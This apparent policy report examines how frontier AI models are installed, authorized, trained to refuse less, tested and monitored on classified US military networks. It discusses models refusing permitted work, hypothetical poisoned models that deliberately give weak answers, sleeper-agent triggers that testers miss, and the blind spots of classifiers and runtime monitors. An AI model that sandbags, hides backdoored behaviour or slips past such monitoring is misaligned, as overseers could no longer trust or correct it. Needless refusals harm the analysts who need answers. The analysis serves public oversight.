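Amazon's and Microsoft's regions are large shared clouds that many cleared customers rent. According to the documentation for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models, Amazon copies each model into accounts that its own staff control, and the model's maker cannot enter those accounts or see prompts there. Customers can send text to a model like Claude, but they do not get its weights. Also according to the documentation, Bedrock does not log the content of prompts unless the customer turns this on, so it may be impossible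 to reconstruct what an analyst asked if logging was off at the time. Microsoft likewise runs OpenAI's models on its own machines and keeps customers' prompts from OpenAI.

Google Distributed Cloud, by contrast, consists of racks of hardware and software that a customer can put in its own building and that keep working without any connection to Google. Google, a contractor or the customer can operate them. If an agency runs the racks itself, Google may have no employees on site, even though it made the model, the cloud software and some of the hardware.

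An agency has the most control when it holds a model's weights on its own machines. It can keep an old version for ten years, modify it or remove any safety software that came with it. Agencies could use the open models that the Pentagon wants from companies such as Reflection in this way. OpenAI said it would not allow this arrangement when it agreed to supply its models only through a cloud.

Hosting seems to have helped decide which model the Pentagon used first. A defence official told Defense One (*It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, 2026) that Claude was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud contract. Google ran Gemini on its own cloud and trained it on its own chips, OpenAI worked primarily with Microsoft, and xAI had partnered with Oracle. Moving a model from one cloud to another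 could undo months of work. On this account, Claude had little competition on classified networks for a year in good part because Anthropic had partnered with Amazon.

### Authorization to operate

After the model is installed, the government must still grant an authorization to operate before people can use it. This is a signed decision by an authorizing official, a senior person in the organisation that will run the system. The official reads the security plan, the assessor's findings and the list of unfixed weaknesses, then decides whether the remaining risk is worth accepting. The system reuses much of the security evidence from the cloud it runs on. If DISA has already examined the locks on the data centre, for example, the official doesn't need to send anyone to inspect them again.

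The official may attach conditions or an expiry date, often three years away. The signed decision and supporting documents go into the organisation's records, which outsiders will rarely see if the system is classified. These documents are still the best record the process produces. If a model did serious damage, an inspector could use them to find out who had accepted which risk, and on what evidence.

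An official can also refuse to authorize a model for reasons that have little to do with security engineering. On February 28, 2026, the day after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorize a Claude model, saying its use was "strictly prohibited", according to the District Court.

The Pentagon's leaders regard these authorizations largely as an obstacle. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026) listed them, along with testing and certification, among the "blockers" it wanted to eliminate. It told its AI office to push for faster reciprocity, so that one official's approval would carry over to another's network. It also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not found in statute. That could include much of the authorization process, because Congress requires agencies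 to secure their systems but much of the detailed procedure for authorizing them comes from the Pentagon's own instructions.

Impatience with the process predates the memo and isn't unreasonable. George Mason University (2025), quoting Air & Space Forces Magazine, noted that approving software for Pentagon networks took "months or years" when Katie Arrington, the acting chief information officer, announced a fast track in April 2025. She planned to have AI tools do part of the work. A commander using two-year-old software also has a security problem, because known vulnerabilities accumulate in old software. But the memo went further than cutting paperwork. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which tells authorizing officials fairly plainly that he would rather they risk approving an imperfectly aligned model than move too slowly.

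### Connecting data and tools

A newly installed model has no access to the analyst's intercepts. The integrator has to connect it to databases and decide what it may do with them, and the officials responsible for each database have to agree. The security plan should then describe each connection. In the memo, the Department of War also gave the AI office more power to obtain data. Anyone who refuses the office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can escalate the matter.

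These connections can change the risk more than a new set of weights does. A model that can only summarise documents may mislead an analyst, who has a chance to notice the mistake, but if the model can send orders to other software, its mistake may take effect before anybody reads it. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, told Scientific American in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude sat "on top" of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It had no connection to weapons or anything else that could act on the physical world. That was the position in early March 2026, but it may not last, because the January memo had already ordered a project to develop agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

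If an integrator gives an approved model a new tool, the authorizing official has to decide whether this is a routine change or a new system that needs another review. The files on the server may be identical either way, so checking only the model's name and version would not distinguish the two.

### Replacing one version with the next

Vincent reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary, justified using several models by saying that the industry's leader changes "every month" and "maybe every week". A model deployed on a classified network, however, does not change. According to the District Court, a deployed Claude model cannot degrade or change by itself, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Michael had warned in March that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, but no one rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it had no technical means of doing this.

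The court found that Anthropic can update Claude only by training a new model, which then completely replaces the old one. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the new model and can decline it. If they accept it, the weights cross the air gap and the operator installs them. A careful operator would run both versions side by side for a while and keep the old one in case the new one causes problems.

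New versions are therefore the provider's main remaining influence over how its model behaves in an enclave. The provider decides how the next model is trained, including what it refuses and how it responds to doubtful instructions. (In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit cites restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude as one reason for upholding the company's exclusion.) The provider can also fix faults that it has found through millions of public conversations and that an agency with an isolated copy would struggle to find. These fixes have no effect in the enclave until the new version is installed there.

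The influence is weaker than control, because the agency can buy from another company or, if its contract and cloud operator allow it, keep the old version. The January memo supports switching by telling programme managers to insist on modular systems whose parts another company can replace without the prime contractor's help.

In principle, the Pentagon could also upgrade a model itself. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon wants intellectual property rights that let it modify AI systems with or without the original developer. The technical rights it usually seeks cover operating, maintaining and installing equipment, but not usually improving it. This used to leave the armed forces dependent on the original manufacturer of a vehicle or aircraft. Upgrading AI without the developer is probably harder. Even with every legal right, a Pentagon team that held Claude's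 weights would lack Anthropic's training data and most of its experience, so it could adjust the model but could hardly produce the next Claude.

It is less clear how long a new version takes to arrive. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. By May 2024, Microsoft had installed it in an isolated cloud for the intelligence agencies, which had yet to test it, so the delay was at least 14 months. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku in March 2024. If its June 2024 date refers to those models, the delay had fallen to about three months. The Department of War now wants the latest models within 30 days of public release, and has made this a primary criterion for future purchases.

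Thirty days is very little time to test a model, move it and connect it to everything that depended on its predecessor. Providers could make this easier by giving the Pentagon access before public release. Otherwise, some step would have to be cut short, and that seems more likely to be the evaluation than the file transfer. It is unclear how often the Pentagon meets the 30-day target.

### Did approval fall from 18 months to under three?

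The best-known claim about speed comes from a May 2026 Reuters story, which KSL carried as *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*. It cited unnamed "newer AI entrants" as saying that, since falling out with Anthropic, the military had cut the time for bringing AI companies onto Secret and Top Secret networks from "18 months or longer" to less than three months. These companies know how long they have waited, but they also have an interest in telling investors and customers that classified networks are open to them.

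The dates leave some doubt about what "less than three months" described. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic on February 27, nine weeks before the story appeared, so a company that started after the break and had already finished must have taken nine weeks or less. Otherwise, the figure described either a company that had started before the break or a timetable that nobody had yet completed.

The two figures may also measure different things. Anthropic waited eighteen months for its facility clearance, which concerned the company rather than a model. A newcomer that puts its model on Palantir's or Amazon's approved platform might get it approved in a fraction of that time, even if officials worked no faster than before.

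In February, people familiar with the dispute told Defense One that replacing Claude with an equally powerful tool on classified networks could take from three months to a year or more. Operators would have to rework the data feeding the models, re-examine how they shared data with the intelligence agencies, and confirm that the new models behaved as expected. But a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models". Both can be right, because the months go into approvals and rebuilding the systems around the model. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months.

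OpenAI and xAI both agreed to classified work in February. On September 10, Michael said that the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago", so Claude's replacements were probably running by July at the latest. That would mean they took about five months or less, which is far quicker than 18 months and doesn't rule out three. But both companies were already Pentagon contractors, so their experience is weak evidence of how quickly a small newcomer could get a model onto a classified network.

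Deployment was no faster on the unclassified side. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil more than six months after work on that version began, following what Defense One's Patrick Tucker called "months of security testing", and Grok took more than eight months from the Pentagon's announcement. Models for routine work such as travel forms took longer to deploy than models for Maven because GenAI.mil had to be ready for three million potential users, whereas Maven already had an approved environment and an integrator used to swapping models.

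Approval has probably become much faster for companies that can use someone else's authorized cloud, though the figure of "under three months" still comes from the vendors. Andrew Mapes, the Pentagon's acting deputy AI chief, said in Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) that the Pentagon hopes to extend GenAI.mil itself to IL6 and IL7. That would be a better test of speed, because each new model would have to cross the air gap on a schedule that users could see.

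## How government editions are trained to refuse less, and who tests them

Providers train public models to refuse requests that could help someone build a weapon, spread a disease or plan an attack. Intelligence agencies often ask about those subjects, usually to prevent such things, so a model that refuses can be useless to an analyst even if it has passed every step of the approval process. A provider that wants agencies as customers therefore has to make its model refuse less, and someone then has to test how else the model has changed.

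### Why public models turn down intelligence work

A public model has very little information about who is typing. Someone who asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium may be a hospital microbiologist or a terrorist, and the provider has to pick one policy for both. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, it refused, and it would presumably have refused an Air Force planner too.

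On the internet, a model also has some reason to be cautious when someone pastes in a page marked Top Secret, because that person is more likely to be handling a leak than doing their job. On a Top Secret network such markings are routine, and an analyst would struggle to sort a thousand intercepts if the model treated each one with the same caution.

The best-documented case of unwanted refusals comes from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which handles federal public health. In 2025, the CDC was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California does not describe the prompts, but they presumably concerned infectious disease. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make Claude usable for the CDC's mission. In an email exchange with the Pentagon that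 began in December 2025, Anthropic described the problem as "now almost resolved".

The government's lawyers later brought up the incident repeatedly in their case against Anthropic. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had caused the refusals maliciously or even negligently, or that the agency was unhappy with the fix.

The court does not specify whether Anthropic fixed the CDC's problem in the model's training or in the separate safeguards. The difference matters on a classified network because an operator can leave out blocking software, but reliably removing trained refusals usually takes more training.

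### What the companies have changed

The only change to refusals that Anthropic has announced for Claude Gov is that it refuses less when working with classified material. Anthropic didn't say how often the ordinary Claude refused such material. It also didn't say whether Claude Gov answers questions that the public model refuses on subjects such as nerve agents. Claude Gov probably answers some of them, since its customers include agencies that track such weapons.

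Anthropic may also have offered Claude Gov to people who don't do classified work. According to the District Court, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced an agreement in August 2025 to deliver it to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement two months earlier that only people in classified environments could use it. The court may have used the name loosely to mean a government subscription to the ordinary Claude.

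When OpenAI announced its classified agreement in February 2026, it said it was "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to enhance performance on national security work". It added that other labs, which it did not name, had reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Yet Axios had reported earlier that month that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for unclassified Pentagon work. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI does not regard those guardrails as "key", or if it made different arrangements for classified networks.

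Little evidence is available on Google and xAI beyond these two accounts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes contract papers the government has released for both companies, but as of September the government had not released those covering their classified deployments. It blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February contract. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but this may only be because the relevant papers are still unreleased.

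### The "minimal refusal rates" document

The clearest evidence of what the Pentagon wanted is a contract document that the government released in a records lawsuit and then disowned. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes it as a version of amendment P00003 to OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract. The document lists work for OpenAI to deliver, including testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". It does not quantify "minimal" or specify which requests a mission model should accept.

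OpenAI says it never agreed to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, called the document an earlier draft from the Pentagon and told The Intercept, "We rejected that language, the department agreed to remove it". The Pentagon also calls it a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. OpenAI and the government also signed a separate paper on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to some version of P00003 that day.

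When The Intercept asked whether the document was final, the Justice Department attorney representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after the reporters contacted OpenAI, the attorney told them to disregard that answer. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, promised a full account of the mix-up and then stopped replying. Days later the attorney said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. No corrected version appears to have become public by early December 2026.

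OpenAI's account is probably right. Lying would be a foolish risk when a judge could order the government to release the real contract, and a records officer can easily pull the wrong file. The Pentagon's denial is weaker because it covers only "any active" contract with OpenAI, so it would still be true if a later amendment had replaced the clause. The February 27 amendment, which allowed classified use, has a section on mission models under the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text. So OpenAI apparently still had mission models to test and refine, but outsiders can't see how the contract now defines them.

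Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the phrase is "likely referring to little or no safeguards". That may go too far, because a refusal rate depends on what people ask. A model that answers every question about intercepted messages and refuses only to fabricate evidence against somebody would have a minimal refusal rate in any agency where hardly anyone asks for that. But the definition doesn't require the model to keep such refusals, so OpenAI could also have met it by removing them all.

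### Testing by the providers and the Pentagon

The provider tests a model first. Anthropic says Claude Gov underwent the same safety testing as all its other models, but it published no results with the announcement. Many safety tests count a refusal as a pass, so a model trained to refuse less might well score lower on some of them. Anthropic did not explain which lower scores, if any, it had accepted.

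In 2025, DefenseScoop asked all four companies about their new Pentagon awards, and only Anthropic responded. According to *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, an Anthropic official gave no details of any testing for the Pentagon but cited a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and leaderboards on which Claude resisted manipulation well. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI work rather than how a particular model behaves, and the leaderboards presumably ranked public models.

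All four of the 2025 contracts also scheduled exercises in which the companies would forecast the dangers of future models for the Pentagon. Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest, and that the labs' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and focused on arms races and speculative "existential" risks. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* likewise notes that industry leaders are taking a larger part in testing and overseeing technology in which they have a financial stake. It makes sense to involve the companies, because they know things about their models that nobody else knows, but the Pentagon still needs to test the models itself.

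The Pentagon's tests of Claude are the best documented, because of the lawsuit. The District Court describes testers giving each new model prompts that imitate real tasks, then comparing its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this evaluation, and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. This kind of test suits the smuggling-ring problem, because testers who already know the answer could give the model a thousand messages and measure how often it picks the wrong man.

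Anthropic supplied the evidence for all this to persuade the court that the Pentagon could catch a sabotaged model. The court's account includes no scores or pass marks, and it does not show whether anyone tested which requests Claude Gov still refuses.

The court also said the administrative record contained no discussion of why such tests would fail to reveal hidden biases. Khlaaf had given DefenseScoop one possible reason the year before. Someone could plant a "sleeper agent" in a commercial model, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, and testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to type it.

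The Pentagon's AI office, which made the four awards in July 2025, has been less forthcoming. When DefenseScoop asked whether and how it had vetted the models beforehand, a defence official replied that the Pentagon would assess their risks during the prototyping work and was "exercising risk management practices", and declined to say more. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's earlier AI centre, said officials had "swung and missed" at an easy question. He wanted them to commit plainly to working with the companies on testing. He thought experimenting was fine, but said the government needed to see the companies' test results and be able to run its own tests before anyone used the models operationally.

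Khlaaf objected that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon had spent on these contracts. She conceded that some experimental and research projects might not require it, and the 2025 awards did pay for prototypes. But she argued that these prototypes needed testing anyway, because the Pentagon had said they would address critical national security challenges. According to The Intercept, the prototypes became the basis of the tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. This supports her argument, because a project that skips testing as an experiment can be in daily use before anyone asks for it to be tested.

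The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently tests whether weapons and other major systems work in realistic conditions. Congress created it in the 1980s, and its director does not answer to the officials who buy those systems. The Pentagon halved the office's size in 2025, according to Khlaaf, who saw the cut as a signal that it wanted to adopt AI faster and with less rigour. It is unclear whether the office has ever tested a government edition, but the cut would have made such testing harder.

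The administration has since issued a memorandum requiring "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI across the national security agencies, although it also mentions "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum is quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. This is a change from the Pentagon's January 2026 memo, which listed testing itself among the "blockers", but it is less significant because the administration has not restored the test office's staff.

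### The Commerce Department's AI centre

The best-known federal tester outside the Pentagon is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 the government had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security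 Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

This makes CAISI's work more relevant to government editions than ordinary tests of a public chatbot. Testers can see what a model would do for a user when its usual refusals are removed. But CAISI mainly measures capabilities that matter to national security, such as how much a model could help an attacker. An intelligence agency also needs to know how often the model's answers would mislead the agency's analysts. In its announcement, NIST did not identify any of the 40 evaluations as covering a government edition.

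CAISI's position has also weakened. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026, and that in May the Commerce Department took details of the three newest agreements off its website without explanation. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal first reported the pause, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, and Senator Budd wrote to two administration officials about it (Budd, 2026). NIST has since posted items about Chinese models, including one released in August, so the pause either ended or did not cover foreign models. If it still covers American models, it applies to those of every company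 that makes a government edition.

Under the June order, Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps set a classified standard for models' hacking abilities and decides which models meet it. The agency reportedly uses frontier models itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outside expert could catch the NSA's mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money, assess the standards first. Outsiders can't judge the administration's wider testing plans either. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

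### Whether results for the public model carry over

Providers usually publish a system card for each major public model, a report on how they tested it and what they found. No system card for a government edition appears to be public, so people outside the government have to infer how these editions behave from tests of the public versions. How reliable those inferences are depends on what the provider changed.

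If GenAI.mil runs the ordinary Gemini weights, as it seems to, public results on translation or arithmetic should mostly hold there. Results on refusals may not, because the instructions and software around the model can differ. In 2025, xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's text. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the episode showed how a company can nudge a model towards a particular view. A test under one set of instructions can therefore be a poor guide to how the same weights behave under another.

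Test results for the public models carry over less to Claude Gov, because Anthropic describes it as a custom set of models. Further training usually changes more than one behavior. A model that learns to keep working on documents marked Secret might also become less wary in other ways, for example towards instructions that an enemy has hidden in an intercepted message. Only a test of the finished model can show whether it has.

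Government testers can run that test by prompting the model. They could do more with the weights, as Shanahan pointed out, such as examining the model's internal workings. But the Anthropic official told DefenseScoop in 2025 that "we do not share our model weights".

Testers also need questions that the model has not seen. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, warned in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test rather than the skill. The 2025 contracts allow the Pentagon to share its own benchmark datasets with the four providers. Sharing them should help the providers build better products, but the Pentagon would then need a second, private set of questions.

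### Needless refusals and useful ones

A needless refusal can do harm. A CDC scientist may need an answer during an outbreak, or a translator may have an hour to make sense of a bomb threat. On the internet they could try another company's model, but a classified network may offer only one. Refusals may also lead people to use unapproved tools. Shanahan was sure in 2025 that Pentagon staff were already using public models against the rules.

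Refusals in public models are also poorly matched to risk. Scale AI and the Commerce Department's centre developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. Even when a model recognised that a question was dual-use, it usually answered. The researchers expected more refusals where a model saw high risk and little benefit, but Scale's research lead told FedScoop that "we actually don't see this dependency". If refusals depend so little on risk, an agency that removes some of them may lose less protection than it seems to.

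The argument against removing trained refusals is that a classified network may have few other safeguards. A refusal works even if nobody reads the logs and no inspector has a need to know. Unlike an investigation, it also comes before the harm. The software that runs beside Claude Gov can score a prompt's risk but can't block the prompt. If an official asked the model to compile files on the president's critics, a refusal could be the only thing that stopped the request that day. It would be a weak barrier, since the official could reword the request or use a different model, but they would at least have to try again.

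This protection applies only to requests that a model should refuse. The analyst's request to find a smuggling ring is legitimate, but the model could answer it wrongly, and only testing or a careful reader could catch the error.

Fewer refusals therefore seem justified for classified documents and for much of the work on weapons and disease, provided that somebody checks the refusals that remain. Who should choose those is less clear. Khlaaf is uneasy about a model with minimal safeguards, but she also told The Intercept that private companies setting the guardrails on a state's military use of AI was "a worrying development", because those decisions are the state's obligation. On that view, the Pentagon should list what its models must still refuse and test for those refusals before every update. It has not published such a list, if one exists.

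## What the provider can see and change after installation

When an analyst on a Pentagon network types a prompt into Claude Gov, monitoring software scores how risky the prompt looks. The software can't block the prompt or change the model's answer, and Anthropic can't read the scores. Anthropic also can't directly see how the Pentagon uses Claude, and it has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed all of this among the undisputed facts in its order of August 27, 2026. The public evidence about what other providers can see and change after installation is less firm.

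"Undisputed" means only that the government produced nothing to contradict Anthropic's sworn declarations, and Judge Rita Lin did not inspect any servers herself. The main witness was Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business. According to AIChief's *Pentagon, Anthropic nearly aligned, court filing reveals*, he previously spent six years at Amazon Web Services overseeing AI deployments for government clients, some in classified environments. He therefore knows how these networks operate, but he works for the company whose business was at stake.

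The evidence concerns Pentagon systems that received Claude through partners such as Palantir. It doesn't establish what Anthropic can see when the CIA uses Claude or the NSA uses Mythos, because those arrangements may be different.

### Risk scores that Anthropic can't read

The court did not specify who can read the scores. The agency and the integrator are the most likely readers, but it is possible that nobody reads them routinely.

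A score is hard to interpret without the conversation behind it. An analyst who tracks nerve agents might produce high scores all day by doing the job properly. On the public service, Anthropic could check what set off an alert and adjust the software if the alert was false. In the enclave, only somebody inside can check, and Anthropic would have to hear from them before it could supply a better version. The scores also probably wouldn't help with the smuggling ring, because a request to sort intercepted messages looks harmless whether or not the model then names the wrong man. An inspector with a year of prompts to review could still start with the highest scores, if the agency had kept the prompts as well as the scores.

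Anthropic gave a fuller account in its parallel case before the federal appeals court in Washington. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) quotes evidence that, after deployment, the company "cannot operate or access any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". A classifier sorts text into categories, such as harmless and dangerous, and a probe checks a model's internal activity for warning signs. Anthropic concluded that it could influence Claude's operation "only prior to operational deployment". It limited the claim to "existing arrangements", so a future contract could give it more access.

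Two months earlier, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* had cited two sources close to the dispute who disagreed about this. One doubted Anthropic's claim that it could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use of Claude. The other said Anthropic did have visibility and was confident its customers were following the usage policy.

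The second source may have meant what Anthropic hears from its partners, since the court ruled out only "direct" visibility. Anthropic's incentives had also changed. Before the lawsuit, the company benefited from suggesting that it knew the military was respecting its limits, but in court it needed to show that it could not interfere. The sworn version deserves more weight because lying under oath is a crime.

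Anthropic hears some things indirectly. The Pentagon's testers send it feedback, and its executives can ask Palantir questions, as one apparently did after the Maduro raid. The 2025 prototype contracts that The Intercept obtained also allow the Pentagon to brief all four providers on "operational missions and threats", to inform the technology they develop. In each case, Anthropic learns only what the government or a contractor decides to tell it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren.

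Anthropic also told the District Court that, apart from the contract dispute, it had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from government customers. Few software companies could say this about any large group of customers. Claude may have done unusually well, or the witness may have been summarising generously. We would also expect only positive feedback if complaints from classified networks rarely reached the company.

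### From a kill switch to poisoned updates

A kill switch would let Anthropic turn Claude off remotely. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, warned in a memo of March 2, 2026, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed the company's limits. The four-page memo was the only analysis behind the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In a declaration on March 17, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

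The government dropped this claim within days. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a hearing that month, Anthropic's lawyer said the company could not alter Claude once it was running on government systems, and the government's lawyer did not dispute this. The government conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, though it said an audit was under way. It never claimed that the audit had found wrongdoing. Michael's next declaration, dated March 24, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government was telling the District Court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

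A remote shutdown was always unlikely on a network with no internet connection, because a remote switch needs some way to receive a signal. A company could instead build in an expiry date beforehand, as with a software licence. But weights are only numbers, so the expiry date would have to be in the software that runs them, which the cloud operator can inspect and replace. AIChief reports that Ramasamy's declaration also ruled out a hidden back door and any way of pushing unauthorised updates.

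The government later argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model, secretly trained to fail or hold back in certain situations. This is harder to dismiss than its earlier argument. Lawfare describes the concern as being about "undisclosed guardrails" that reflect the company's own view of morality. For example, a new Claude might pass every test and then give deliberately weak answers whenever a prompt concerned autonomous drones. The air gap would not prevent this, because the Pentagon itself would carry the faulty weights across it.

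In its April *Order* (2026), the D.C. Circuit told both sides to address whether and how Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that it made little difference whether the court considered the model already in use or a later one, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. Judge Karen Henderson, on the same panel, said she saw no evidence of malice. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the government can decline to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

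Anthropic also argued that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of disputing them in public. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic planned sabotage, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon could detect a poisoned model from any provider. The District Court pointed out that many defence technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The two courts reached different results under different laws, and neither identified a test that would reliably find such a function.

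The argument about poisoning also creates a problem for trained refusals, the only safeguard a provider can be sure will cross the air gap with the weights. A provider may consider a refusal to pick targets without human approval a safety feature, but a commander who discovers it during a battle may see it as sabotage. Which it is depends largely on whether the provider disclosed it. A provider could therefore answer much of the government's complaint by telling the Pentagon before delivery what its model would still refuse.

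### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI describes almost the opposite arrangement for its February 2026 agreement on classified networks. It says it runs the safety stack itself, has "full discretion" over it, and can update the classifiers. The company says this will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon does not cross OpenAI's limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

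That is much closer to the access that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of having. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it, according to testimony that the District Court found undisputed. Three days later, the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, which says it controls software between soldiers and the model. Either the Pentagon minded a vendor's continuing access much less than its case against Anthropic implied, or OpenAI has less control than it suggests, though both could be partly true.

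OpenAI is not supplying models for "edge" devices, such as a computer aboard a drone, so its weights should stay in data centres. The company argues that its models therefore can't power fully autonomous weapons. Keeping the model in the cloud does prevent a drone that has lost its radio link from using it. But while the link works, a cloud model could in principle choose targets and send them to the drone.

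Running a model in a classified cloud does not by itself give OpenAI a live connection to it. A classifier on an ordinary commercial cloud could alert the company within seconds, but an alert raised in a classified enclave stays on the classified side unless somebody arranges for it to leave.

### Can OpenAI "independently verify" its limits?

OpenAI would first have to move its classifiers, and every later update to them, into the enclave through much the same transfer process as model weights. This is feasible, since classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they monitor. The delay could matter, though, if users found a way around a classifier and the fix took weeks to arrive.

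Once installed, the classifiers would read prompts and answers and write their alerts to a log. In the standard Amazon and Microsoft designs, the agency or integrator holds this log and the provider can't read it. To read it, OpenAI would need a special arrangement, such as accounts on the classified network for its own cleared staff. OpenAI hasn't said whether it has one.

For staff at OpenAI's ordinary offices to check the results, some information must then cross the air gap in the other direction, which is harder than getting software in. The government treats a prompt about a secret operation as secret, so an official would have to review the text and remove anything sensitive before it could leave. That official would work for, or answer to, the organisation that OpenAI wanted to check. Even the fact that a classifier raised 14 alerts about surveillance in one week might be classified,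 because it could reveal what the agency was working on.

"Independently" is therefore the doubtful part of the claim. Cleared OpenAI employees could check some uses from inside the enclave, but the Pentagon controls their accounts and decides what they need to know. A company that can verify compliance only while its customer allows it access isn't verifying independently in the usual sense.

Classifiers also process only text. If somebody uploads a list of phone numbers and asks which people on it know one another, the request reads the same whether the numbers belong to foreign smugglers or to Americans, and whether or not the agency obtained them lawfully. A classifier also can't detect whether a person reviewed the model's recommendation before acting on it if the review happened in another program. It would catch someone who openly asked for help spying on American protesters, but most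 officials who wanted to break a limit would probably be less obvious.

Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a message to Anthropic's staff, which The Information published and the District Court summarised. He was writing about a rival, hours after the Pentagon had said it would break with his company, so his view should be heavily discounted. But Anthropic had much more experience of classified networks then, and the monitoring software on Claude Gov could neither block a prompt nor report to its maker. OpenAI may have negotiated something better. OpenAI made its claim the day after signing, in the future tense, and it is unclear whether the company has since verified anything this way.

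### Engineers inside, colleagues outside

OpenAI also relies on its staff as a safeguard. According to The Intercept, the released contract amendment of February 27 provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside the military and help government employees install and use the system. They may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations around the world. OpenAI says the engineers will have clearances and that cleared safety and alignment researchers will be "in the loop", but it doesn't specify what these researchers will do. They might read alerts, approve unusual uses, or only give advice when asked.

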